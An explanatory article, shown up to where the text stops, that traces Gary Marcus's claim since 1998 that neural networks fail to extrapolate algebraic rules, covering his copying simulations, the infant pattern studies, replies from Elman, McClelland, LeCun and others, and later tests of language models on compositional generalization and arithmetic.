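# Gary Marcus's argument that neural networks cannot learn general algebraic rules

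## The original argument, 1998 to 2001: why trained networks failed to extend a rule

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist who has argued since 1998 that neural networks, trained in the usual way, learn patterns that hold close to their training examples but miss rules that hold for every case. His favourite example is the simple rule of copying whatever is given. The dispute began over the small networks of the 1990s and has continued through the language models of 2026. It now involves four claims, which could be true or false independently: that certain networks fail to extend rules, that language models fail in the same way, that the machinery for rules has to be in place before learning starts, and that the remedy is to combine networks with symbolic programs. The early work is mostly about small networks and why they fail, with a more tentative proposal about built-in machinery.

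### Networks, variables and rules

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has a number called its activity. Input units take their activity from the data. Every other unit adds up the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One or more layers of hidden units usually sit between the input and output units. The weights start out random. For each example, back-propagation, the standard training method, compares the network's output with the correct answer (the target), calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process many times.

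In an ordinary computer program, by contrast, a programmer can write *total cost = item cost × number ordered*, and the line works for any price and quantity. "Item cost" is a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything of a given kind. Temporarily assigning it a particular value, such as 12, is called a binding. Marcus calls the whole line an algebraic rule, meaning a relation between variables that holds for everything they can stand for, familiar or not. Symbol manipulation is computing by explicit operations on variables.

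In the 1980s many psychologists began using neural networks as models of the mind, and some hoped to do without mental rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that put English verbs into the past tense with no stored rule "add *-ed*". Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, objected that people extend rules to items they have never encountered. For example, someone who is told that *blicket* is a verb can immediately say *blicketing*.

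To support the objection, Marcus needed a kind of rule that a learner could not appear to follow just by using memory. He describes it most fully in *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), where he calls it a "universally quantified one-to-one mapping". "Universally quantified" means that the rule covers every input in its domain, and "one-to-one" means that each input has its own output. Copying, f(x) = x, is such a rule, as are doubling and adding *-ed* to a verb stem. Sorting numbers into odd and even is not, because a learner can classify a new number correctly by reusing an earlier answer. Under a one-to-one rule, every new input needs a new output, so the learner cannot reuse an earlier one.

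### Copying 1111

Suppose that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. What goes with 1111? The people Marcus asked said 1111, but 1110 fits the examples just as well, because the last digit is 0 in all four.

Marcus trained a network with four input units (one per digit), a few hidden units and four output units. He trained it only on inputs that ended in 0. When he then gave it 1111, it generally returned 1110.

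In binary, the training items are all even numbers, 1111 is 15, and 1110 is 14, so the network behaves as if the rule were "copy even numbers, and subtract one from odd ones". Marcus had used the same function in 1998 to show that a set of examples does not by itself determine the rule. After seeing 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8, nearly everyone expects 7→7, but 7→6 is also consistent with those examples.

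The training space is the part of the input space where the training examples lie, which in this case is all the inputs that end in 0. The item 0110 was not among the four examples above, but it lies inside the training space, and networks of this type can copy it correctly, which is called interpolation. The item 1111 lies outside, so copying it correctly would be extrapolation. *Relations between Variables* claims that networks that spread a variable over several binary units and learn by back-propagation generalize one-to-one rules inside the training space but never outside it.

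### Training independence

The reason is in the equation for changing a weight. For the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*,

change in weight = η × δⱼ × aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activity of the sending unit, δⱼ is the error signal at the receiving unit, and η is a small constant, the learning rate.

Take the input side. The fourth input unit is 0 in every training example. So aᵢ is 0, the product is 0, and the weights leaving that unit keep their random starting values however long the training runs. Whatever the network learns about the other three digits never reaches them. (If the unit is stuck at some value other than 0 the algebra is messier. Marcus reports that, in practice, the network then learns only to give that value every time.)

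Now the output side. With the usual squared error, the signal at an output unit is

δⱼ = (tⱼ − aⱼ) × f′(netⱼ)

with tⱼ the target for that unit, aⱼ its actual activity, and f′(netⱼ) the slope of its activation function. Nothing in the expression refers to any other output unit. Three output units may have learned to copy perfectly, and the fourth gets no benefit from it. Its target has been 0 on every trial, and its weights settle on producing 0.

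Marcus calls these two facts together training independence. He grants that output units do influence one another in a network with hidden layers, because the error signal at a hidden unit sums over all the output units it feeds. But the hidden units then serve as a new set of inputs, and each output unit still has to learn its own connections from them, separately from its neighbours. This step is the loosest in the derivation, and the only one he argues in words instead of algebra. He extends the conclusion to Hebbian learning, an older method that strengthens a connection in proportion to the activities at its two ends, because it also multiplies each change by the sending unit's activity.

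In the training data, the last digit is never 1, and the network extends that zero probability to new inputs. Marcus doesn't call this a malfunction, because the extension is mathematically sound, but people don't generalize this way.

Marcus ran a second simulation to test whether the network failed only because some units had never been used in training. He gave a network a fifth input unit as a switch. When the switch was on, the network had to copy the other four digits, and when it was off, it had to invert them, so that 1110 became 0001. He trained inversion on all sixteen possible inputs, but copying only on inputs whose fourth digit was 0. When asked to copy 1111, the network failed again, even though it had been trained on both values of the fourth digit during inversion.

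He found the same failure with words. Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, had built a well-known network that reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word, using a separate unit for each word. Marcus trained it on *a rose is a rose* and on matching sentences about lilies and tulips, then gave it *a blicket is a ...*. It did not predict *blicket*. Training it beforehand on sentences such as *the bee sniffs the blicket* made no difference, so once again the network did not fail simply because the word was unfamiliar.

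### What the argument leaves open

Marcus says outright that networks can have rules. If each input unit has a connection of weight 1 to the matching output unit and no connection to the others, the network copies every input, and its wiring diagram is essentially that of a copy circuit in a digital computer. The limit he describes is on what training will find. He contrasts this with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 argument that two-layer networks could not even represent certain functions.

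Much also depends on how many units represent each variable. Suppose a single input unit represents the number x by its activity and feeds a single linear output unit. The output is then mx + b for every x, and training can only set m and b. Such a network must represent a rule (Marcus adds some caveats about nonlinear units and unusual encodings), and it learns copying from very few examples. But it can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as which telephone number goes with which name in a directory.

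People don't always generalize freely either. In one experiment Marcus cites, volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers adjusted their aim there, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance from those locations. Marcus says a network with training independence may be the better model for tasks like this.

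If a network with many units per variable does come to copy every input, *Relations between Variables* counts it as implementing an algebraic rule, and therefore as a form of symbol manipulation rather than an alternative to it. This definition is reasonable, but it makes Marcus's argument harder to refute, because he can count a network's failure as confirmation and attribute its success to a rule. The argument is still testable because he says in advance which designs will fail.

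He also lists what a system needs in order to handle rules:

1. a way to tell variables from their instances, as textbooks do by printing *x* in italics;
2. a way to represent relations between variables, such as y = x + 2;
3. a way to bind an instance to a variable, such as x = 7;
4. a way to apply an operation to any instance at all, so that "copy" copies whatever it gets;
5. a way to extract such relations from examples.

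The network with one unit per variable meets all five, though only for a narrow range of functions. Marcus favours an account of the brain based on registers, small memory cells that hold a value until something overwrites it, and a set of basic instructions, such as "copy" and "compare", that work on any value a register can hold. This proposal, which he calls a hunch in 2001, later developed into the claim that the machinery must be built in. He also mentions work by Paul Smolensky and others on learning methods without the locality that causes the problem, and says it merits study.

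### The infants

If free generalization is basic to the mind, it should appear early in life. In January 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published a study of seven-month-old infants that became the best-known evidence for his argument. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that followed one pattern, either ABA (*ga ti ga*, *li na li*) or ABB (*ga ti ti*, *li na na*). The researchers then played test sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, from a speaker behind a flashing light, and timed how long the infant looked towards the light. Infants in such experiments tend to look longer at what surprises them. Because every test syllable was new, infants could not tell the two patterns apart just by having learned which syllables tend to follow which.

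Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In the second experiment, the test syllables differed in phonetic features that had not varied during exposure. For example, all the exposure consonants were voiced, so the infants could learn nothing from them about how voiced and unvoiced sounds alternate. The third experiment compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition. Each experiment had sixteen infants.

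| Experiment | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, new pattern | Infants who looked longer at the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA against ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| The same, with phonetic features controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB against ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Elman's network, which Marcus ran on the same material, could not predict how the new sentences would continue.

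Later studies weakened the evidence that infants have this ability at seven months. In 2007 Marcus and other colleagues found that infants learned such patterns from syllables but not from tones, instrument sounds or animal noises, unless they had first heard the pattern in speech. Four laboratories later repeated the ABA and ABB experiment with 96 infants and the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time. These findings don't undermine the argument about networks, since adults clearly answer 1111 and inflect verbs they have never heard.

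### The replies

Elman published the first answer, before the infant study appeared. Elman (1998), in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, pointed out that "outside the training space" can mean either handling a familiar word in a position where it has never occurred or responding to a feature the network has never experienced. He said Marcus had the second in mind, and this failure did not trouble him because animals and people show similar limits. Cats raised without sight of horizontal stripes fail to develop the neurons that respond to them, and Japanese speakers have trouble telling *r* from *l*. He added that an infant arrives at the laboratory with months of listening experience, while a network has typically been exposed only to what the simulation contains. He described giving each word its own unit as a modeller's convenience that made the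 problem artificially hard.

He offered a simulation for the more interesting sense. He trained a network on sentences in which *boy* never appeared as a direct object, then looked at what it predicted after *the girl talks to*. Early in training, it rated *boy* as unlikely. After 10,000 training trials, it treated *boy* as an acceptable continuation, because *boy* had appeared in the same contexts as *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob*, and the network's hidden units had come to represent all of them similarly. With much more training, it rated *boy* less likely again, as if the language did not allow the word in that position.

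This is a useful form of generalization, but as Marcus pointed out, it doesn't affect the copying result, because many words can follow *talks to*, so the function is not one-to-one, and because the test falls inside the training space. He also argued that if words share units, a network can no longer show several possible next words at once without confusion. For example, if *a* is 1010, *b* 1100, *c* 0011 and *d* 0101, then *a* and *d* together give 1111, and so do *b* and *c*. Elman's early version with shared units still made many mistakes after five passes through 10,000 sentences. The comparison with the cats is harder to dismiss, at least for the infants, because nobody had measured their previous experience.

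McClelland and David Plaut addressed that weak point in 1999. They wrote that networks generalize when a new item activates some of the same units as the old ones, but that this overlap can occur in internal representations the network learns, even if it is absent from the raw input. They suggested that the syllables may have varied in loudness and that the infants tracked the pattern of louder and softer sounds. Alternatively, the infants' hearing might register whether a sound is the same as the one before, in which case simple statistics over "same" and "different" would be enough to learn the pattern. Marcus agreed about the overlap and said he had made nearly the same point himself. But he argued that people often generalize where there is no overlap, so models that depend on it are the wrong models for those tasks.

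In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus considers a model by Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga with units that detect "same" and "different". He notes that the units' response to any pair of items is fixed in advance, like an instruction in a microprocessor. By his definition, they perform an operation over variables. Nobody could settle in 1999 whether a network could learn such a detector for itself, as attention circuits in later language models appear to do for ABA and ABB patterns.

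The same issue came up that year in a sharper exchange over a network that Mark Seidenberg and Elman had trained to sort syllable strings by pattern. A teaching signal indicated whether syllables matched, and the trained network then handled new syllables. Marcus said that they had hidden the rule. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, replied that feedback does not turn a network into a rule, and that Marcus was stretching the word "rule" to fit whatever networks turned out to do. Marcus conceded that their network contained no rule but answered that the teacher did: for all syllables x and y, if x = y then output 1, else output 0. He has the stronger argument on this narrow point, since the infants had no such teacher, but Seidenberg and Elman's warning about stretching the word "rule" is fair.

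By 2001 at least nine models of the infant data were in print. Marcus reviewed them and concluded that those that captured the result had an operation over variables, often one the modelers had not pointed out. Thomas Shultz's model, for example, used one unit per word position. A network by Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes challenged this conclusion because it had no such operation and still learned new sentences faster when they followed the old pattern. Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao derived a new prediction from the network. After some experience with *wo fe wo*, infants should look longer at *fe wo fe* than at *fe wo wo*, but they looked longer at *fe wo wo*.

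### A theorem about sameness

These exchanges relied on particular simulations, and a critic could always propose another network. Twenty years later, *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) replaced part of the argument with a proof. The paper's task is judging whether two letters are the same, which is closely related to copying. A learner is given AA, GG, LL and MM as examples of good words and AG, LM, GL and MA as examples of bad ones. It must then rate YY and YZ, although Y and Z were not in its training examples.

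Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to word w after training on data D. Let τ be the operation that changes a Y in second place to Z and a Z in second place to Y, and leaves every other word alone. Two conditions matter:

- τ(D) = D. The swap leaves the training data unchanged, which is true here because neither letter occurs in it.
- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Applying the swap to the training data and the test word alike makes no difference to the rating.

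The proof is that L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Since τ turns YY into YZ, the learner must rate the two words equally, so it gets at least one wrong.

The main step is to show that real training methods meet the second condition. With one-hot encoding, where each letter has its own input unit, τ exchanges two input units. Their starting weights come from the same random distribution and training never distinguishes them, so exchanging them does not change the distribution of the network's ratings. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove this for multilayer networks of any depth under standard gradient training, and for a family of recurrent networks. One trained network may happen to prefer YY, but across many random starts there is no tendency to do so. The result also holds for any encoding that gives the letters mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length. The network here has only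 one output unit, so the failure comes entirely from the input side and does not depend on Marcus's point about output units.

The proof does not apply to every encoding. The three researchers trained networks on the 24 doubled letters from AA to XX and 48 mixed pairs, repeating the training forty times for each design. With one-hot and perpendicular codes, the networks showed no sign of having learned sameness for Y and Z. In a third condition, each letter's code had three 1s placed at random among 26 positions, so Y and Z shared units with letters used in training. The networks then rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY on average, but did not reach the correct ratings of 1 and 0. The difference was only slight in the recurrent networks. This is much what McClelland and Plaut would have expected.

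Another experiment used images of handwritten digits. One network learned to recognize the digits, and a second, trained only on 0 to 7, judged from the first network's output whether two images showed the same digit. The second network did better on 8 and 9 when the first was badly trained, because the outputs for different digits then overlapped and the second network could use that overlap. A well-trained recognizer produces something close to a one-hot code, so the theorem's obstacle applies again.

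The theorem supports Marcus where his assumptions hold and shows how much his argument depends on them. Its first condition is also fragile, because fewer swaps leave the data unchanged as the data get richer, and one informative example containing Y is enough to break the symmetry. In Marcus's favor, Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that even with overlapping codes, one can construct input vectors perpendicular to everything in training. The network cannot tell a matching pair from a mismatched one on these vectors, although they may not represent any letter. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave readers to decide whether the partial success with overlapping codes counts against Marcus, and they leave transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as an open question.

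## The argument against deep learning and the dispute with Yann LeCun, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a neural network with many layers beat every competitor at ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. Deep learning, which trains such networks on large amounts of data, soon became the dominant method in AI. Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning was only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He expected it to have trouble with cause and effect, logical inference, and abstract ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to", the last of which raises the copying problem again.

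Marcus made his full case against deep learning in the essay *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018. He recalled his old copying experiment and extended its conclusion to the networks of the day. They were more complex, he wrote, but they still learned by back-propagation and depended just as heavily on their training data.

This step is an argument from resemblance, because his derivation does not fully apply to modern networks. Training independence holds where each unit learns its own connections, but some modern designs share connections. The best-known example is convolution, which Yann LeCun, later the chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), pioneered for images. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights at every position in a picture, so whatever it learns about a circle in the top left also holds in the bottom right, even if no training image had a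 circle there. Marcus agrees that convolution solves this problem, which is related to the copying problem, but he says deep learning has no general solution. He therefore needed evidence that modern networks failed in the way he would expect from his old argument.

### Ten concerns, and how many are about rules

The 2018 essay lists ten concerns. Marcus treats extrapolation as the problem underlying several of them, so he does not list it separately. He names four as extensions of it: the need for data, poor transfer, weak open-ended inference, and the ease with which people can fool a network. The others vary in how closely they relate to rules.

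| Concern | Connection with the argument about rules |
|---|---|
| Needs a great deal of data | Direct. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can apply the word at once |
| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | Direct. A small change to the task can put it outside the training space |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Close. Clauses inside clauses call for rules that apply to any phrase |
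| Struggles with open-ended inference | Partial. It also takes background knowledge |
| Is easily fooled | Partial. Marcus counts it, but a network can make such errors for other reasons |
| Does not combine well with prior knowledge | Partial. A network has no obvious place to put "all men are mortal" |
| Presumes a stable world | Weak. Any statistical method suffers when the world changes |
| Is not transparent | Separate |
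| Does not distinguish cause from correlation | Separate |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Separate, though Marcus says it follows from the others |

A reader could accept the three separate concerns and reject everything Marcus says about variables, or the reverse. His conclusion was milder than his reputation suggests. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many", and to combine it with symbolic programs.

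### The evidence from modern networks

One of Marcus's main pieces of evidence was an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on reading comprehension. They took sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages and added an irrelevant sentence to each passage. For instance, they added a line about the jersey number of someone named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" to a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks. Mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. The networks clearly understood less than one would expect from their original scores, but the result is weak evidence about whether they could learn algebraic rules. A network that picks out names near words from the question would make the same mistake, whether or not it could represent variables.

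In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a test much closer to Marcus's own. They built a miniature language of 20,910 commands. A network reads a command such as *jump twice* and has to write out the actions, JUMP JUMP. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard tool for translation. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Even with 4% of the commands in training, accuracy was about 93%.

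Next, they trained networks on *jump* only by itself, but on *run*, *walk* and *look* in all their combinations. They then tested the networks on commands such as *jump twice* and *jump around left*. The best network scored 1.2%.

The same test with *turn left* produced about 90%, which helps to explain the failure with *jump*. The action of turning left is also part of the correct answer to commands such as *walk left*, so the network had practised producing it among other actions, whereas it had produced JUMP only in answer to the bare command. This fits Marcus's point that each output unit has to learn its own connections, although Lake and Baroni did not derive the result from it. Accuracy on new *jump* commands rose gradually with more examples, from 38.3% after training on 8 different combinations to 88.4% after 32. A learner with the rule "*x twice* means *x x*" would have needed no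 such examples. When the correct answer was longer than any in training, the networks scored 20.8% at best.

The network may have failed on *jump* because nothing in its training data showed that *jump* was the same kind of word as *walk*. Lake and Baroni attributed the failure partly to this, because the network had not learned to represent *jump* similarly to the verbs it knew well. But a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), found that networks also failed when the test only rearranged familiar words. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concluded that recurrent networks generalize by similarity, "just like conjectured by Jerry Fodor and Gary Marcus". Baroni worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, so some of the best support for Marcus came from LeCun's company.

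Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that the benchmark was flawed too, because it did not always measure the generalization it was meant to. Networks that did well on it did not necessarily do well at recovering the command from the actions.

### "Mostly wrong"

Marcus and LeCun had debated amicably at New York University in 2017. Marcus wrote in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that LeCun had approved a list of points on which they agreed. The tone changed with the 2018 essay, which LeCun dismissed on Twitter as "mostly wrong".

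The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output, and that neural translation worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. LeCun backed him, as Synced reported in *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). The objection is serious because most sentences occur only once even in a huge collection of text, so a translation system constantly has to generalize to sentences that were not in its training data. Marcus can answer that those sentences still resemble the training data, as the randomly chosen commands did in Lake and Baroni's first test. But if so, a great deal of useful language ability is possible without extrapolation in his sense.

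Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, went further than LeCun. In 1990 he had edited a journal issue on combining networks with symbols, but by 2015 he was comparing symbols to the aether, which physicists once wrongly thought carried light. That year the three men ended a survey in *Nature* with a call to replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". Hinton later likened spending on symbolic AI to investing in petrol engines when electric ones were available. Marcus, who collected these remarks, complains that Hinton never gave a detailed argument for them. Hinton was sometimes too optimistic about deep learning. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, but by 2022 it had not replaced any.

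Bengio debated Marcus in December 2019. Marcus recalls that Bengio explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead describes a civil discussion in which both acknowledged that the two camps needed to work together. By then, Bengio was interested in getting networks to reason slowly and deliberately, which Marcus thought looked a lot like an attempt to build in what symbols provide.

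### A wall, or a limit on one method

By 2022 the argument had moved to large language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that the models' predictions improved steadily as the models and their training data grew, a pattern known as "scaling laws". Some researchers hoped that enough scale would produce general intelligence. Marcus replied in his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so better prediction does not necessarily bring better comprehension. He added that the laws are observations about past models and might stop holding, much as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also cited research from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but improved little in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

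Marcus cited the 2021 NetHack Challenge as an example of what symbols could still do. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorize the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that it won because the game requires reasoning about objects and their relations in situations that are always new. That may be part of the reason, but the contest did not isolate the ability to follow rules. Programmers can write what they know about a game into a symbolic program, whereas a network that learns by playing has to discover it.

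Marcus drew a distinction between having symbols and processing them algebraically, which helps clarify the dispute. A symbol is just a code. In the ASCII standard, for example, 01000001 stands for the letter A. Marcus accepts that the vectors language models use to represent words look a lot like symbols in this sense. But he doubts that the models process them with operations that work on any value, the way a word processor's copy command works on any text.

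Critics took the title to mean that progress was over. Marcus denies having said so, and the text supports him, since he argues there that deep learning alone will not be enough and recommends hybrids. But he did write that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", which proved wrong. Later models improved greatly at reasoning and common sense, two of the measures he had named, although developers also changed how they trained the models and connected them to other programs. Current models no longer make some of the mistakes he cited. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had continued a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus also doubted a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that computers would soon read legal documents and give medical advice, which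 they now do. His worry about trustworthiness has held up better, because fluent models still sometimes invent facts.

The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that Marcus would publish a list of a model's errors, and the next version would fix most of them. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly but said that the underlying problem remained. He could be right, but if the problem can remain after the errors are fixed, the lists were never good evidence for it. Lake and Baroni's approach is better because they chose a whole class of items on which a learner that has the rule would answer differently from one that relies on similarity.

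### Can a network learn to manipulate symbols?

LeCun gave his fullest answer later in 2022, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. They agree that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They say the real question is whether engineers have to build that ability in or a network can learn it from examples, as people learn long multiplication at school.

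They begin with earlier limits that critics had called insurmountable. In the 1960s critics said that networks could not compute non-linear functions, later that they were too hard to train, and then that they needed too many hand-labelled examples. Researchers found a way past each problem. Symbolic AI, the critics' preferred alternative, did less well because experts could not write down rules for every ambiguous situation. Researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s without finding a "silver bullet", and many hybrids did not come close to neural networks in performance.

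Browning and LeCun's technical objection is that a hand-written module for discrete symbols interferes with training. Back-propagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, so every step between the weights and the output needs a smooth slope. The module has no such slope, so the error signal cannot pass back through it. Browning and LeCun also fear that forcing all reasoning through such a module would create a bottleneck and lose solutions that networks find and programmers would not.

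The dispute rests on different views of the mind. Browning and LeCun attribute to Marcus the nativist view that people are born with machinery for symbols, and that language and mathematics grow out of it. On the empiricist view, symbols are mainly a cultural invention for communication, and people learn to use them with general abilities that evolved for other purposes. Reasoning can then come in degrees. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle. Browning and LeCun think a system can overcome such failures as it becomes more competent. They say Marcus thinks it can't, because he believes that "if you don't have symbolic manipulation at the start, you'll never have it".

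In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus denies believing that neural networks cannot learn to manipulate symbols, and points out that in 2001 he had called this unlikely, not impossible. He then distinguishes how a system arises from how it works. He argues that a network that learns to manipulate symbols uses both neural and symbolic processes, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He also says that overcoming earlier obstacles is weak evidence that deep learning will solve the next problem, especially when networks have had the same trouble with generalization for decades. His example is Minerva, a Google model that scored 50% on a hard high-school mathematics test yet struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

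Marcus still favored innate machinery because the simple networks he had studied failed to learn rules, infants seemed to extend rules to new cases very early, and a little built-in structure, such as LeCun's convolution, makes learning more efficient. LeCun's plan for future AI also had six built-in modules, and Marcus asked why symbol manipulation alone should be left out.

Some of this quarrel is over words. Browning and LeCun use "hybrid" for a network with a hand-made symbolic module attached, while Marcus uses it for anything that does both kinds of processing. If a network taught itself algebra, that would count against the need for hybrids by their definition but support it by his. "Innate" is almost as ambiguous. Marcus says that either symbol manipulation is innate or something else innate makes it learnable, and nobody who designs a learning system could disagree with that. He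 also overstates LeCun's change of mind when he calls it a "monumental concession". Browning and LeCun grant that a machine must be able to use symbols, as a person does with pencil and paper. They explain Hinton's position similarly, saying that the right behaviour matters, whatever mechanism produces it.

The remaining disagreements are about facts and engineering. Marcus wants to build in as much existing knowledge as possible, while LeCun wants a system to learn as much as possible for itself. They also disagree about whether networks of roughly the current type could learn to manipulate symbols reliably. In 2022, Marcus thought they could not. But all three authors agreed that scale alone would not be enough.

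### A network trained to be systematic

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand *John saw Mary* can also understand *Mary saw John*, and that nothing about neural networks explains why the two abilities should go together. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) challenged this argument by testing directly whether a network could learn to link such abilities. They took a small standard transformer, with no added symbolic parts, and changed only its training.

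They trained it on 100,000 miniature languages. In each one, nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, so that *dax* might mean a red circle and *dax fep* three red circles. The network received a few worked examples and a new phrase to interpret. Because the meanings changed from one language to the next, it had to learn what *dax* meant from the examples, rather than memorize it, and use that meaning in the new phrase. This is very close to binding a value to a variable.

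On a new language, 25 volunteers answered exactly right 80.7% of the time. The best version of the network got every item right when its most probable answer was used. A version of the method also cut the error rate on the old *jump* test to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same type of network with ordinary training. This is strong evidence for Browning and LeCun's position, because the ability came from practice rather than from a built-in module.

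The network failed completely on the test with longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni reported some success with new rules but concluded that their method alone would not let a standard network handle tasks unlike those in its training. Marcus had described the same limit for single items, and here it applied to whole tasks.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) gave the published network 100 new phrases built from the rules in Lake and Baroni's own test. It interpreted 51 of them correctly regardless of which words stood for which colours, and it never got 25 of them right. On one phrase it did much worse when yellow was the colour it had to generalize to. The training languages had included rules for repeating an item two to eight times, but the network could not learn to repeat one nine times. It also could not learn to output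 an item just once, which is the rule Marcus started with, f(x) = x.

When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised repeating things three and five times. They expect people would have no trouble with this, but neither they nor Lake and Baroni have tested anyone on it.

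## Tests of rule-following in language models, 2023 to 2026

Goodale and Mascarenhas could test a network on rules it hadn't been trained on because they controlled its training. Outsiders rarely know what text a company trained a large language model on, so they can't be sure which questions lie outside its training space. Researchers have instead picked tasks that have a simple general rule, made the problems longer or changed the details, and checked whether the models stayed accurate. Marcus relies most on three such papers, from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The models tested in them are now old, so their scores are not a guide to current systems.

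### Multiplication and familiar fragments

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models had learned a method of multiplication that works for numbers of any length, like the long multiplication taught in schools. On products of two three-digit numbers, OpenAI's ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and its successor GPT-4 59%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. It fell the same way on larger versions of two other tasks, which were logic puzzles about who lives in which house and a problem about picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two that are next to each other.

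To test whether more training would help, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3, training it further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Adding the full working to every training example didn't help, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000. Marcus had described the same pattern, interpolation without extrapolation, in much smaller networks.

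To trace the source of the correct answers, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and arrows from the numbers that produced it. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6 for the next step. The researchers then counted how often each fragment of the graph appeared in the training examples. Fragments were much more common in training when the model's final answer was right. On four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of familiar computations instead of applying a general procedure. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is correlational because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

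Dziri and colleagues also prove that errors build up over many steps. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of getting *n* steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, the chance of getting a hundred steps right is about 37%. They note that their proofs apply to any solver that is accurate but imperfect. This would include a person who knows long multiplication and occasionally slips, so we can't use the proofs to determine whether a solver lacks the rule.

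### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. A model may have seen some of them, with their answers, in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates, with variables for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. The new numbers were about as large as the old ones, to keep the arithmetic equally easy. The team, mostly at Apple, tested 25 models.

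The 2024 paper "GSM-Symbolic" tested models on longer versions of maths word problems with extra conditions, and on versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

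| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
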